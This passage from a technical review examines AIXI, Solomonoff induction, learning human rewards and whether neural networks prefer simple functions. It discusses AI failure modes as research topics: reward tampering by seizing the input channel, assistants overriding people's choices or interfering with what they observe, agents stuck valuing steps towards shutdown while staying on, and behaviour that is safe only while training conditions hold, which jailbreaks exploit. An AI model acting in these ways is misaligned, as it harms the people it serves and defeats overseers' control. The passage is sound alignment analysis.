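The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are close in length to the shortest explanation, but not that they are more probable than the reasonable pair. A 20-bit difference is tiny compared with a policy of a billion bits, but under the universal prior it makes the shorter pair about a million times more probable. If the reasonable pair were the shortest, the prior could therefore favour it strongly. If it is instead 1,000 bits longer than the shortest and $c$ is 20, the odds in favour of each degenerate pair are at least $2^{980}$ to 1. The conclusion therefore depends on the reasonable pair being longer than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture.

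The negated pair does not necessarily change the agent's behaviour by itself. If the agent considers only these two pairs and the negated one is 5 bits longer, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the reasonable pair. The agent's expected reward is then 31/33 of the reasonable reward, so it acts exactly as if it were certain that the reasonable pair was correct. But under the theorem, the negated pair could also be the shorter one, and then the agent would do the reverse of what people want.

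One of their arguments for the conjecture is that human irrationality is extremely complicated. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. I don't think this argument is strong, because any program that reproduces human behaviour has to reproduce such quirks, so they lengthen the degenerate pairs just as much.

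Their better argument is that a reasonable pair contains more information than the behaviour alone. From it we can calculate how far each action falls short of the best one for that person, in every situation. For the degenerate pairs this shortfall is trivial. It is always zero for the first two explanations in step 3, and the same at every step for the anti-rational one. The list of a person's mistakes would add few bits if a short rule could derive it from the behaviour, and about 20 if we had to pick it out from a million equally simple candidates.

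Armstrong and Mindermann expect the choice to be much wider than that. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their answer after hearing an argument. Philosophers have looked for a simple theory of rationality for thousands of years without success, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

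A similar construction in physics is a reason for caution. We could describe the universe with laws that do nothing and an initial state that lists everything that will happen. This description is at most slightly longer than the shortest one, yet most people expect the shortest description to contain the real laws. The shortest description of a person might likewise contain their wants and weaknesses. This conjecture seems plausible to me, but nobody has tested it. The shortest description might instead simulate the person's neurons and contain no part that we could identify as a reward function.

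### Adding assumptions about people

People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building a few into the agent so that it can learn the rest from data.

A wrong assumption can be worse than none. A common assumption is noisy rationality, under which a person takes each action with probability proportional to $e$ to the power of its value. Suppose the weak-willed person eats cake 20 evenings in a row. Their true rewards are 0.4 for eating cake and 0.6 for not eating it, which under noisy rationality give cake a probability of 45 per cent each evening. Rewards of 1 and 0 give it 73 per cent. The evidence therefore favours the false rewards by about 16,000 to 1, and the agent becomes more confident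 of them each time the person eats cake again.

If the designers know a person's planner, the person's mistakes need not prevent them from inferring what the person values. *Human irrationality* (2021) studies this case, and counts a person as irrational if their planner does worse than the best policy for at least one reward function. If a rational person refuses cake, we learn only that they prefer refusing, but if the weak-willed person refuses it even though temptation adds 0.5 to the appeal of eating it, we learn that they prefer refusing by at least 0.5.

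Even an agent with the correct pair might override people's choices. In the example, it could raise the person's reward from 0.4 to 0.6 by forcing them to refuse the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an agent that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from them. Their formalism has no term for self-determination, so designers would have to add one separately.

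### Looking inside the person

Evidence other than behaviour might distinguish pairs that behaviour cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, a full house, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, which is consistent with two exactly opposite reward functions. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, because he seems confident, that he will.

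If Alice were a program, we could read her code to tell which version she is. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading the code only works if a variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance. With a human Alice, we would have to work out what her brain activity represents, which requires further assumptions.

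### Treating the person as a partner

In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot observes the person without interacting with them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposed a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows what it depends on. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. For example, a robot that isn't sure whether the person wants cake can ask, and the person gains by answering helpfully.

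The robot still has to interpret the person's answer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the robot's update depends on the person's entire policy, which determines how probable each action is under each possible reward. A robot that modelled the person as perfectly anti-rational would take "no cake, please" as a request for cake. The game gives the person good reasons to communicate, but the designers still have to supply a model of how people do so, and that model is a normative assumption.

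Cohen and colleagues' argument about reward tampering applies to any advanced agent with a learned goal, so they are also concerned about inverse reinforcement learning. The robot in an assistance game observes the person's actions only through a device such as a camera or a keyboard. Its observations therefore fit both the hypothesis that the person wants what they typed and the hypothesis that what counts is whatever the keyboard registers. Under the second hypothesis, the robot gains by doing the typing itself.

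People face the same ambiguity and still learn what others want. But if Armstrong and Mindermann are right, people do this with the help of shared assumptions that a robot with only a preference for short programs would lack.

Solving the game correctly doesn't remove every worry either. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that when neither side sees everything, the best possible assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even if the human plays optimally.

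### Separating means from ends

A method can also fail when people are perfectly rational, if it misinterprets their choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream. In the second case, health is her terminal goal, something she wants for itself, and eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, a means to health.

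They show how much a small confusion can matter with a world of three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with probability $\epsilon$ at each step.
- In the instrumental state, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal state.
- In the terminal state, the reward is $M$, after which the agent returns to the common state.

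Let $M$ be 100 and $\epsilon$ be 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best any policy can do. Suppose the agent learned the rewards from people and came to believe the instrumental state is worth 5. It expects about 1.03 per step from going round the cycle and 5 per step from staying in the instrumental state, so it stays there forever and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

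Much less confusion than this can trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues measure confusion by how far each state's learned reward shifts from its true reward towards its value, which includes the rewards that people expect to follow. With these numbers, a shift of just over 2 per cent is enough.

A standard method of learning rewards produces the largest possible shift. The method has people compare short clips of behaviour and assumes that they judge only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues assume instead that people also consider what is likely to follow, a model from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). They prove that if each clip shows a single step and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the method learns each state's value, up to a constant, and treats it as the reward. In the three-state world with $\epsilon$ at 0.01, this traps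 the agent whenever $M$ is above about 1.01. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

The theorems about the trap cover only this small world, but something similar has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on rewards learned from people, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The agent could return to the top rung any number of times but finish the level only once.

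Marklund and colleagues expect the same danger wherever the states people really want are hard to revisit and the steps towards them are easy to repeat. Their most awkward example is an agent whose operators want it to shut down. If the agent has learned to value steps towards shutting down, it can collect reward for them only while it stays on.

Better methods can separate means from ends, given further assumptions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives conditions under which one method separates the true reward from a bonus for states that lead to it. These conditions include a reward that depends only on the current state and a predictable result for every action. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* suggests that learning from comparisons between clips may require weaker assumptions than inferring goals from actions, but the designers still need a correct model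 of how people choose.

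## Do results about an uncomputable agent apply to neural networks?

To infer what people want from their behaviour, a helper needs assumptions about how they decide. Similarly, a learner can use data to predict what comes next only if it starts out expecting some continuations more than others. AIXI and its variants take these initial expectations from the universal prior. Companies build neural networks, and nobody programs that prior into them. For the theory's results to apply to neural networks, the networks would have to learn roughly as if they used the universal prior, and agents built from them would have to plan roughly as AIXI does.

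Ebtekar and colleagues make the strongest current case for the part about learning. They argue that only algorithmic information theory explains where a learner's initial expectations should come from.

### Why experience cannot supply the first assumption

In their main example, an unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. We observe that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and we want to predict what it returns for 0. Sixteen of its values are still unknown, so $19^{16}$ functions fit the observations, or about 288 quintillion. For each of the 19 possible answers, exactly $19^{15}$ of these functions return that answer for 0. If we start by treating all functions as equally likely, the three observations don't help us predict the value at 0, and each answer has a probability of 1/19. This is a no-free-lunch theorem: averaged over all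 possible functions, no method of prediction beats guessing on inputs it has not seen.

Most people would still answer 0, because the rule $f(x) = x$ fits. But $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ also fits, if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19, and this rule returns 9. The second rule looks contrived, but statistical learning theory doesn't favour the first. The theory gives a reason to choose from a small family of functions, which is unlikely to fit the data by accident, but no reason to prefer one small family to another. The rule $f(x) = x$ belongs to the family of straight lines $a_1x + a_0$, which has 361 members, and the chance that any of them fits three random observations is only about 5 per cent. The contrived rule belongs to the family $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$, which also has 361 members and the same chance of fitting.

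The same counting argument applies if we appeal to our experience that simple rules tend to work, because expecting them to work again is itself a prediction about unseen cases. We can treat each past problem as a single observation and the function behind the next problem as the unknown value. However many problems we have solved, equally many possible continuations lead to each of the $19^{19}$ functions that could come next.

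The argument also applies to evolution. Each creature in a vast hypothetical population is born computing one fixed function. Every day the creatures receive a new number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. But if the original population contained all functions in equal shares, only one survivor in 19 gets through the fourth day, the same share as on the first. On this account, selection does better in nature because the starting population was never uniform. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that simple circuits can compute turn up more often than others.

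### Simplicity relative to what the learner already has

Solomonoff induction starts with a preference for short programs, but a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Any prior can be described as a preference for short descriptions in some language. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give up on an absolute notion of simplicity. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they favour predictors that are *accessible*, or easy to reach from the information the learner already has. Someone who has to spell out *Hamlet* needs a long description, but a computer connected to the internet can fetch it with a one-line command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title.

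To formalise this, they give the universal machine $U$ a second input tape, $q$, which holds everything the learner already knows. For an AI system, $q$ might contain programming languages, software libraries and a copy of the web. Let $M^q(x)$ be the probability that a random program with access to $q$ produces output beginning with $x$. This is Solomonoff induction with background information, and the complexity of $x$ relative to $q$ is $\log_2 1/M^q(x)$ bits.

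Now take any rival predictor with program $p$. The information it has about the data, beyond what is in $q$, is the number of bits by which access to $p$ reduces that complexity:

$$MI^q(p:x) = \log_2\frac{1}{M^q(x)} - \log_2\frac{1}{M^{p,q}(x)}$$

Their Theorem 3 states that for every $p$, $q$ and $x$,

$$\text{loss of } M^q - \text{loss of } p \;\le\; MI^q(p:x) + c$$

where both losses are total log-losses on $x$, and $c$ depends only on $U$. The proof is another use of dominance. One fixed program can read $p$ from the tape and imitate it, so $M^{p,q}(x)$ is at least a constant times the probability that the rival gave to $x$. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

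The older bound allowed a rival to lead by the full length of its program. If that program includes a million random bits unrelated to the data, the older bound allows a lead of about a million bits, while Theorem 3 allows almost none. A rival whose program already contains the outcomes of 1,000 coin tosses in the data can still lead by about 1,000 bits, because no predictor without those outcomes could have matched it.

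Another theorem limits how anyone could obtain such a rival. A program of $r$ bits with access to $q$ and unlimited coin tosses is unlikely to generate a predictor with more than about $r$ bits of information about the data. Ignoring constant factors, the chance that it exceeds this limit by ten bits is at most about 1 in 1,000. Ebtekar and colleagues assume that a computer could in principle simulate every physical process, including the work of engineers. On that assumption, engineers can give a predictor the information they already have but cannot create more.

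### How much of the complaint about machines remains

For prediction, this answers much of the complaint that simplicity depends on the machine. A designer torn between Python and LISP can put interpreters for both in $q$, and choosing between them then takes only a short pointer. We still have to choose a machine, because we can build any finite amount of background information into the machine itself. Solomonoff induction with $q$ is then ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different machine, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge. But we can now choose the machine by asking whose information it should contain, and that question usually has a factual answer.

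The theorem guarantees only that no predictor we could actually obtain will do much better than $M^q$, which may still predict badly. It also covers only log-loss, which lets an uncertain predictor hedge by giving each outcome a probability of one half. If the system must instead guess 0 or 1 at every step and we count its mistakes, an adversary can construct a sequence on which every guess is wrong, although either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time. Those two rules contain almost no information, so the bound fails. No computable process generates this sequence, and Ebtekar and colleagues suspect that a weaker bound holds for other kinds of loss. Still, an agent has to commit itself whenever it acts, and Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior shows how completely a change of machine can alter what AIXI does.

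It also matters whether past data are part of the sequence to be predicted or are placed in $q$. If the sequence begins with a million zeros, Solomonoff induction becomes almost certain that the next bit is 0. If the zeros are in $q$ and a new sequence starts, the probability of a 1 never falls below some fixed positive number, however many zeros are in $q$, because the predictor has to compete with rivals that are judged on the new sequence alone. Most of the proofs about imitators and cautious agents use one long history. A pretrained language model that receives a fresh prompt is arguably closer to the case where the past is in $q$, which would hold its training data or the weights learned from them.

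### Do networks prefer simple functions?

Trained networks often do well on new data, although nearly all the functions that fit their training data would fail there, so something must favour the better functions. The usual difficulty in testing whether this is a preference for simplicity is that experimenters cannot switch the preference off. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found a way to turn it down. (The version in *Nature Communications*, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025), has no question mark.)

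They studied functions that take seven binary inputs and return 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore $2^{128}$ functions. As a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, they measured how much a standard compression method shortened the list of each function's 128 outputs. They then set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up enormously more often than complex ones when the random weights were small, but this bias was weaker with larger weights.

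Next they trained networks of both kinds on 64 of the inputs until the networks made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About $2^{64}$ functions fit such a training set. When the target was simple, the network with the strong preference made far fewer errors than the other. When the target was very complex, both did badly. Choosing at random among the functions that fit was no better than guessing. Over 1,000 training runs per target, the network with the weaker preference typically learned a function more complex than the target.

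Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. This was not enough to offset the growth in the number of functions, which doubles with every extra bit of complexity. If each extra bit also halves the probability of any particular function, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. But if it takes two extra bits to halve the probability, functions of 100 bits are together $2^{25}$ (about 33 million) times as likely as functions of 50 bits. The network with the strong preference was close to the first case, which is also roughly how the universal prior behaves.

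This is good evidence that a bias towards simplicity causes networks to generalise, at least in a small system, because the experimenters varied the bias and the errors changed with it. It is weaker evidence that networks are biased towards functions with short programs. The compression method detects repetition, so it would miss the pattern in the digits of π, which a short program can print. The experiment therefore can't show whether networks are biased towards functions that are simple only in Kolmogorov's sense.

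Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 result that suggests where the preference comes from. Buzaglo and co-authors proved that in wide networks, a disproportionately large share of the parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Narrow networks resemble small circuits, and circuits that have memory and can repeat steps resemble programs. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the preference extends to all short programs and how much it affects practical training methods.

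### What compression can guarantee

A different line of evidence starts with networks that have already been trained and asks how far we can compress them. If a description of the trained network takes $K$ bits, and the $m$ training examples are independent, then with probability $1-\delta$

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Suppose a network has a billion parameters of 16 bits each and trains on a billion examples (the figures are invented). If we describe the network without compressing it, the last term is about 2.4, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1. If we can compress the network to 10 million bits, the term falls to about 0.06. In 2024, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues published such bounds for large language models that are "non-vacuous", meaning that they rule something out. In a second paper that year, they treated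 individual tokens as data points to extend the bounds to larger models.

Ebtekar and colleagues count these papers as positive indications but consider it still unclear, after much investigation, whether such bounds explain the success of practical networks. A bound of this type shows that a compressible network will do about as well on new data of the same kind as it did in training. It does not explain why a compressible network could fit the training data. That depends on whether the sorts of pattern common in the world are also the sorts the network tends to learn.

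### Networks trained on random programs

We can also try to teach a network Solomonoff induction directly. Suppose the training sequences come from many sources, and source $\nu$ supplies a share $w(\nu)$ of them. The predictor with the lowest average log-loss is then the Bayesian mixture with those weights. If the sources are random programs, the mixture is Solomonoff induction, except that training must limit program length and running time.

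Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) did this at Google DeepMind in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They trained five types of network, each in three sizes, for 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences. That is about 16 billion symbols, which is little compared with the training data of a language model.

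Larger networks predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict, as the theory implies. Every type of network also beat a benchmark calculated from a shortened version of the program that produced each sequence, even though the networks were never given the programs. But the benchmark is loose because it counts only one program, while Solomonoff induction would count all the programs with the same output.

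A cleaner test used a restricted class of random sources for which the exact Bayesian mixture can be computed. The largest Transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) and the largest LSTMs (an older type that reads one symbol at a time) both matched this ideal predictor. A network can therefore learn to predict as if it averaged over a great many hypotheses by Bayes' rule, at least when the hypotheses all share a simple structure.

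The evidence that the networks learned something universal is weaker. Grau-Moya and colleagues took the networks trained on random programs and tested them on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The Transformers showed only a small gain in accuracy. Transformers trained on the tasks themselves failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

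Ebtekar and colleagues add another reason for caution, based on the no-free-lunch theorem. A network that perfectly fits data from random programs could still produce any output on sequences outside its training set. If it does well on those sequences, the data can't fully explain why, and the network must have had a suitable inductive bias before training.

### A link to the geometry of networks

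For a network, "simple" might mean that many parameter settings give nearly the same behaviour, but it was unclear how this relates to program length. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) prove a connection in one direction. Their proof uses singular learning theory, which studies models where different parameter settings can produce the same predictions. The theory assigns each model a learning coefficient $\lambda$, which acts as an effective parameter count. In a regular model, where different parameter settings always produce different predictions, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters.

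Their proof builds one program that behaves like a Bayesian learner. It picks parameter values at random from the prior and uses them to generate data, specifying the values more and more precisely as it goes along. At step $t$ the remaining imprecision changes the log-probability by at most about $1/t^2$. These errors add up to at most $\pi^2/6$, so the program loses no more than about 2.4 bits however long it runs. By dominance, Solomonoff induction then needs at most a constant number of bits more than the Bayesian learner. For $n$ independent observations, its total log-loss is at most roughly

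$$\text{loss of the best parameters} + \lambda \log n + \text{constant}$$

With a million observations, a regular model with 1,000 parameters has $\lambda = 500$ and needs about 10,000 bits for its parameters. A model with the same number of parameters but $\lambda = 20$ needs about 400 bits.

This is only an upper bound. A quite different program might describe the same data much more briefly, so a high learning coefficient doesn't show that the data are complex. The theorem also concerns exact Bayesian learning, and it assumes independent observations and a model that gives every outcome at least some minimum probability. It shows that Solomonoff induction can take advantage of the kind of simplicity found in networks, but the arguments about deceptive models depend on network training favouring short programs, which the theorem does not show.

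### What happens to the guarantees in an approximation

Suppose a network does approximate a Bayesian mixture, with an average excess log-loss of at most $\eta$ bits per sequence. Li and Teng showed that its predictions can still be useless in a single rare environment. They also prove a result for the cases in between, where the network faces a family of tasks that made up a share $\lambda$ of its training (here $\lambda$ is a proportion, not the learning coefficient). Its average extra error on that family is at most

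$$\ln 2\,\Big(\sqrt{\log_2 (1/\lambda)} + \sqrt{\eta/\lambda}\Big)^2$$

If $\eta$ is 0.01 bits, this is about 9 when the family made up 1 per cent of training and about 7 million when it made up one part in a billion. (Li and Teng drafted their proofs with AI tools and report that they checked them.) Developers can therefore protect a rare but important family of tasks by adding examples of it to the training data. But they have to know which family to add, and the safety arguments are mostly about situations nobody has foreseen.

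Approximation also makes the choice of machine matter more. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most $c$ bits, switching between the machines increases an exact predictor's loss by an amount of order $c$. For an approximate predictor, Li and Teng's bound has a second term of order $4^c\eta$, where $\eta$ is the approximation error. When $c$ is 10, $4^c$ is about a million.

Learning from a finite sample adds another difficulty. A network may assign zero probability to an event that never occurred in its training data, and its log-loss is infinite if that event then happens. Li and Teng show that the expected log-loss can be infinite for any finite amount of data, although the average squared error stays under control. A Solomonoff predictor never assigns zero probability to a computable possibility, and several proofs about cautious agents rely on this.

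### Philosophical objections to the standard

Rathmanner and Hutter regard Solomonoff induction as a gold standard for inference. Several philosophers disagree, among them Tom Sterkenburg, Daniel Herrmann and Sven Neth.

Sterkenburg argues that the convergence theorems do not justify Occam's razor. They hold for any mixture that gives every computable hypothesis some weight, whichever hypotheses it favours, so in his view the substantive assumption is that the world is computable, not that it is simple. Herrmann makes a related objection to a theorem of learning theory that people often cite in support of simple hypotheses. The theorem works because there are few short hypotheses, and any equally small set chosen in advance would work equally well, even a set of complicated ones, as the two families of 361 functions illustrate.

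Ebtekar and colleagues concede most of this. They do not claim that the world is likely to be simple and, like Sterkenburg, they ask what "low complexity" is relative to. They reply that a learner has to start somewhere, and Theorem 3 shows that no accessible starting point is much better. That seems a reasonable answer to someone choosing a predictor, but it gives no assurance that the predictions will be right.

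Neth's objection is harder to answer. When critics object that Solomonoff induction depends on the choice of universal machine, its defenders reply that predictors on different machines converge as data accumulate. When critics object that no computer can run these predictors, defenders reply that we can approximate them. Neth argues that the two replies are in tension, because computable approximations need not converge. Theorem 3 does not resolve this, since it allows the ideal predictor unlimited time. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that runs all programs in parallel, but to compete with a 100-bit predictor it may need about $10^{30}$ times that predictor's running time. They leave the trade-off between computation and data outside the scope of their paper, although it is central for neural networks.

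### Can anyone test the theory?

Another common objection is that the theory of an idealised agent yields no predictions that an experiment could refute. This is partly right, because nobody can calculate what AIXI would do in a realistic situation, and a defender could explain away almost any result by choosing a different universal machine or different background information.

Narrower claims are testable. If a preference for simplicity explains why networks generalise, weakening it should harm generalisation most when the target is simple, and Mingard and colleagues found that it did. Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument about imitators in an experiment with Mixtral. Both groups had to replace program length with something they could measure, so a negative result might have reflected a poor substitute rather than a mistake in the theory.

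Ebtekar and colleagues also propose using Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor, to diagnose failures. For example, image classifiers sometimes tell water birds from land birds by looking for water in the background. If the ideal predictor would make the same mistake with the same data and background information, a better algorithm won't help, and the designers need to supply more information. If it wouldn't, a better algorithm could help. The distinction is useful, but researchers have to settle each case by argument because nobody can run the ideal predictor.

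Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to safety training. Let $E$ be any condition that held throughout training and fails after deployment, and call a response "saferous" if it is safe while $E$ holds and dangerous otherwise. The training data fit "be saferous" exactly as well as "be safe". They observe that most techniques for jailbreaking language models, which trick them into giving forbidden answers, amount to introducing such a condition. This shows that the ambiguity has practical consequences, but not that the universal prior correctly predicts which jailbreaks will work.

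### From a good predictor to an agent like AIXI

AIXI combines Solomonoff induction with planning to maximise reward, so even conclusive evidence that networks approximate the induction would cover only half of it. A language model that only predicts text could match the universal mixture perfectly and still have no reason to protect a reward channel. The argument about reward tampering applies only to an agent that treats reward as its goal and plans far ahead, and researchers still dispute whether training produces one.

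AIXI Labs believes that powerful long-horizon agents converge towards some version of AIXI. It concedes that its argument needs to be more rigorous, and it is unsure what path the convergence would take or how close to AIXI the agents would come.

The simplest argument that trained agents converge to AIXI is that better training produces agents that earn more reward, and AIXI by definition has the highest expected reward under its prior. But an agent could come extremely close to AIXI's expected reward without ever behaving like AIXI in the situations that matter to us, because our world may have too little weight in that prior to affect the total much. The risk arguments require the agent's behaviour to converge, including in rare situations, where Li and Teng's results give the least reason to expect it.

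Wyeth provisionally takes what he calls a modest stance, treating AIXI as the minimal model that captures the problems of aligning a superintelligence, whether or not real agents converge to it. Textbook models usually leave out traps, so they miss the central difficulty of how an agent should generalise when a mistake might be permanent. AIXI Labs says it would rather study efficient algorithms that have guarantees in environments with traps, but none exist. It also expects that a theory built only on efficient algorithms would have to replace deep learning altogether.

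On the modest stance, results that show AIXI misbehaving transfer to neural networks more easily than results that show an idealised agent is safe. If an ideal learner tampers with its reward under stated assumptions, anyone who expects a network to behave better can be asked which assumption the network violates. The network may well violate one, for example by having a short horizon or a goal other than reward. A safety proof is weaker evidence about networks because it often depends on the agent giving tiny but accurate probabilities to events it has never seen, and a network may get those probabilities wrong.
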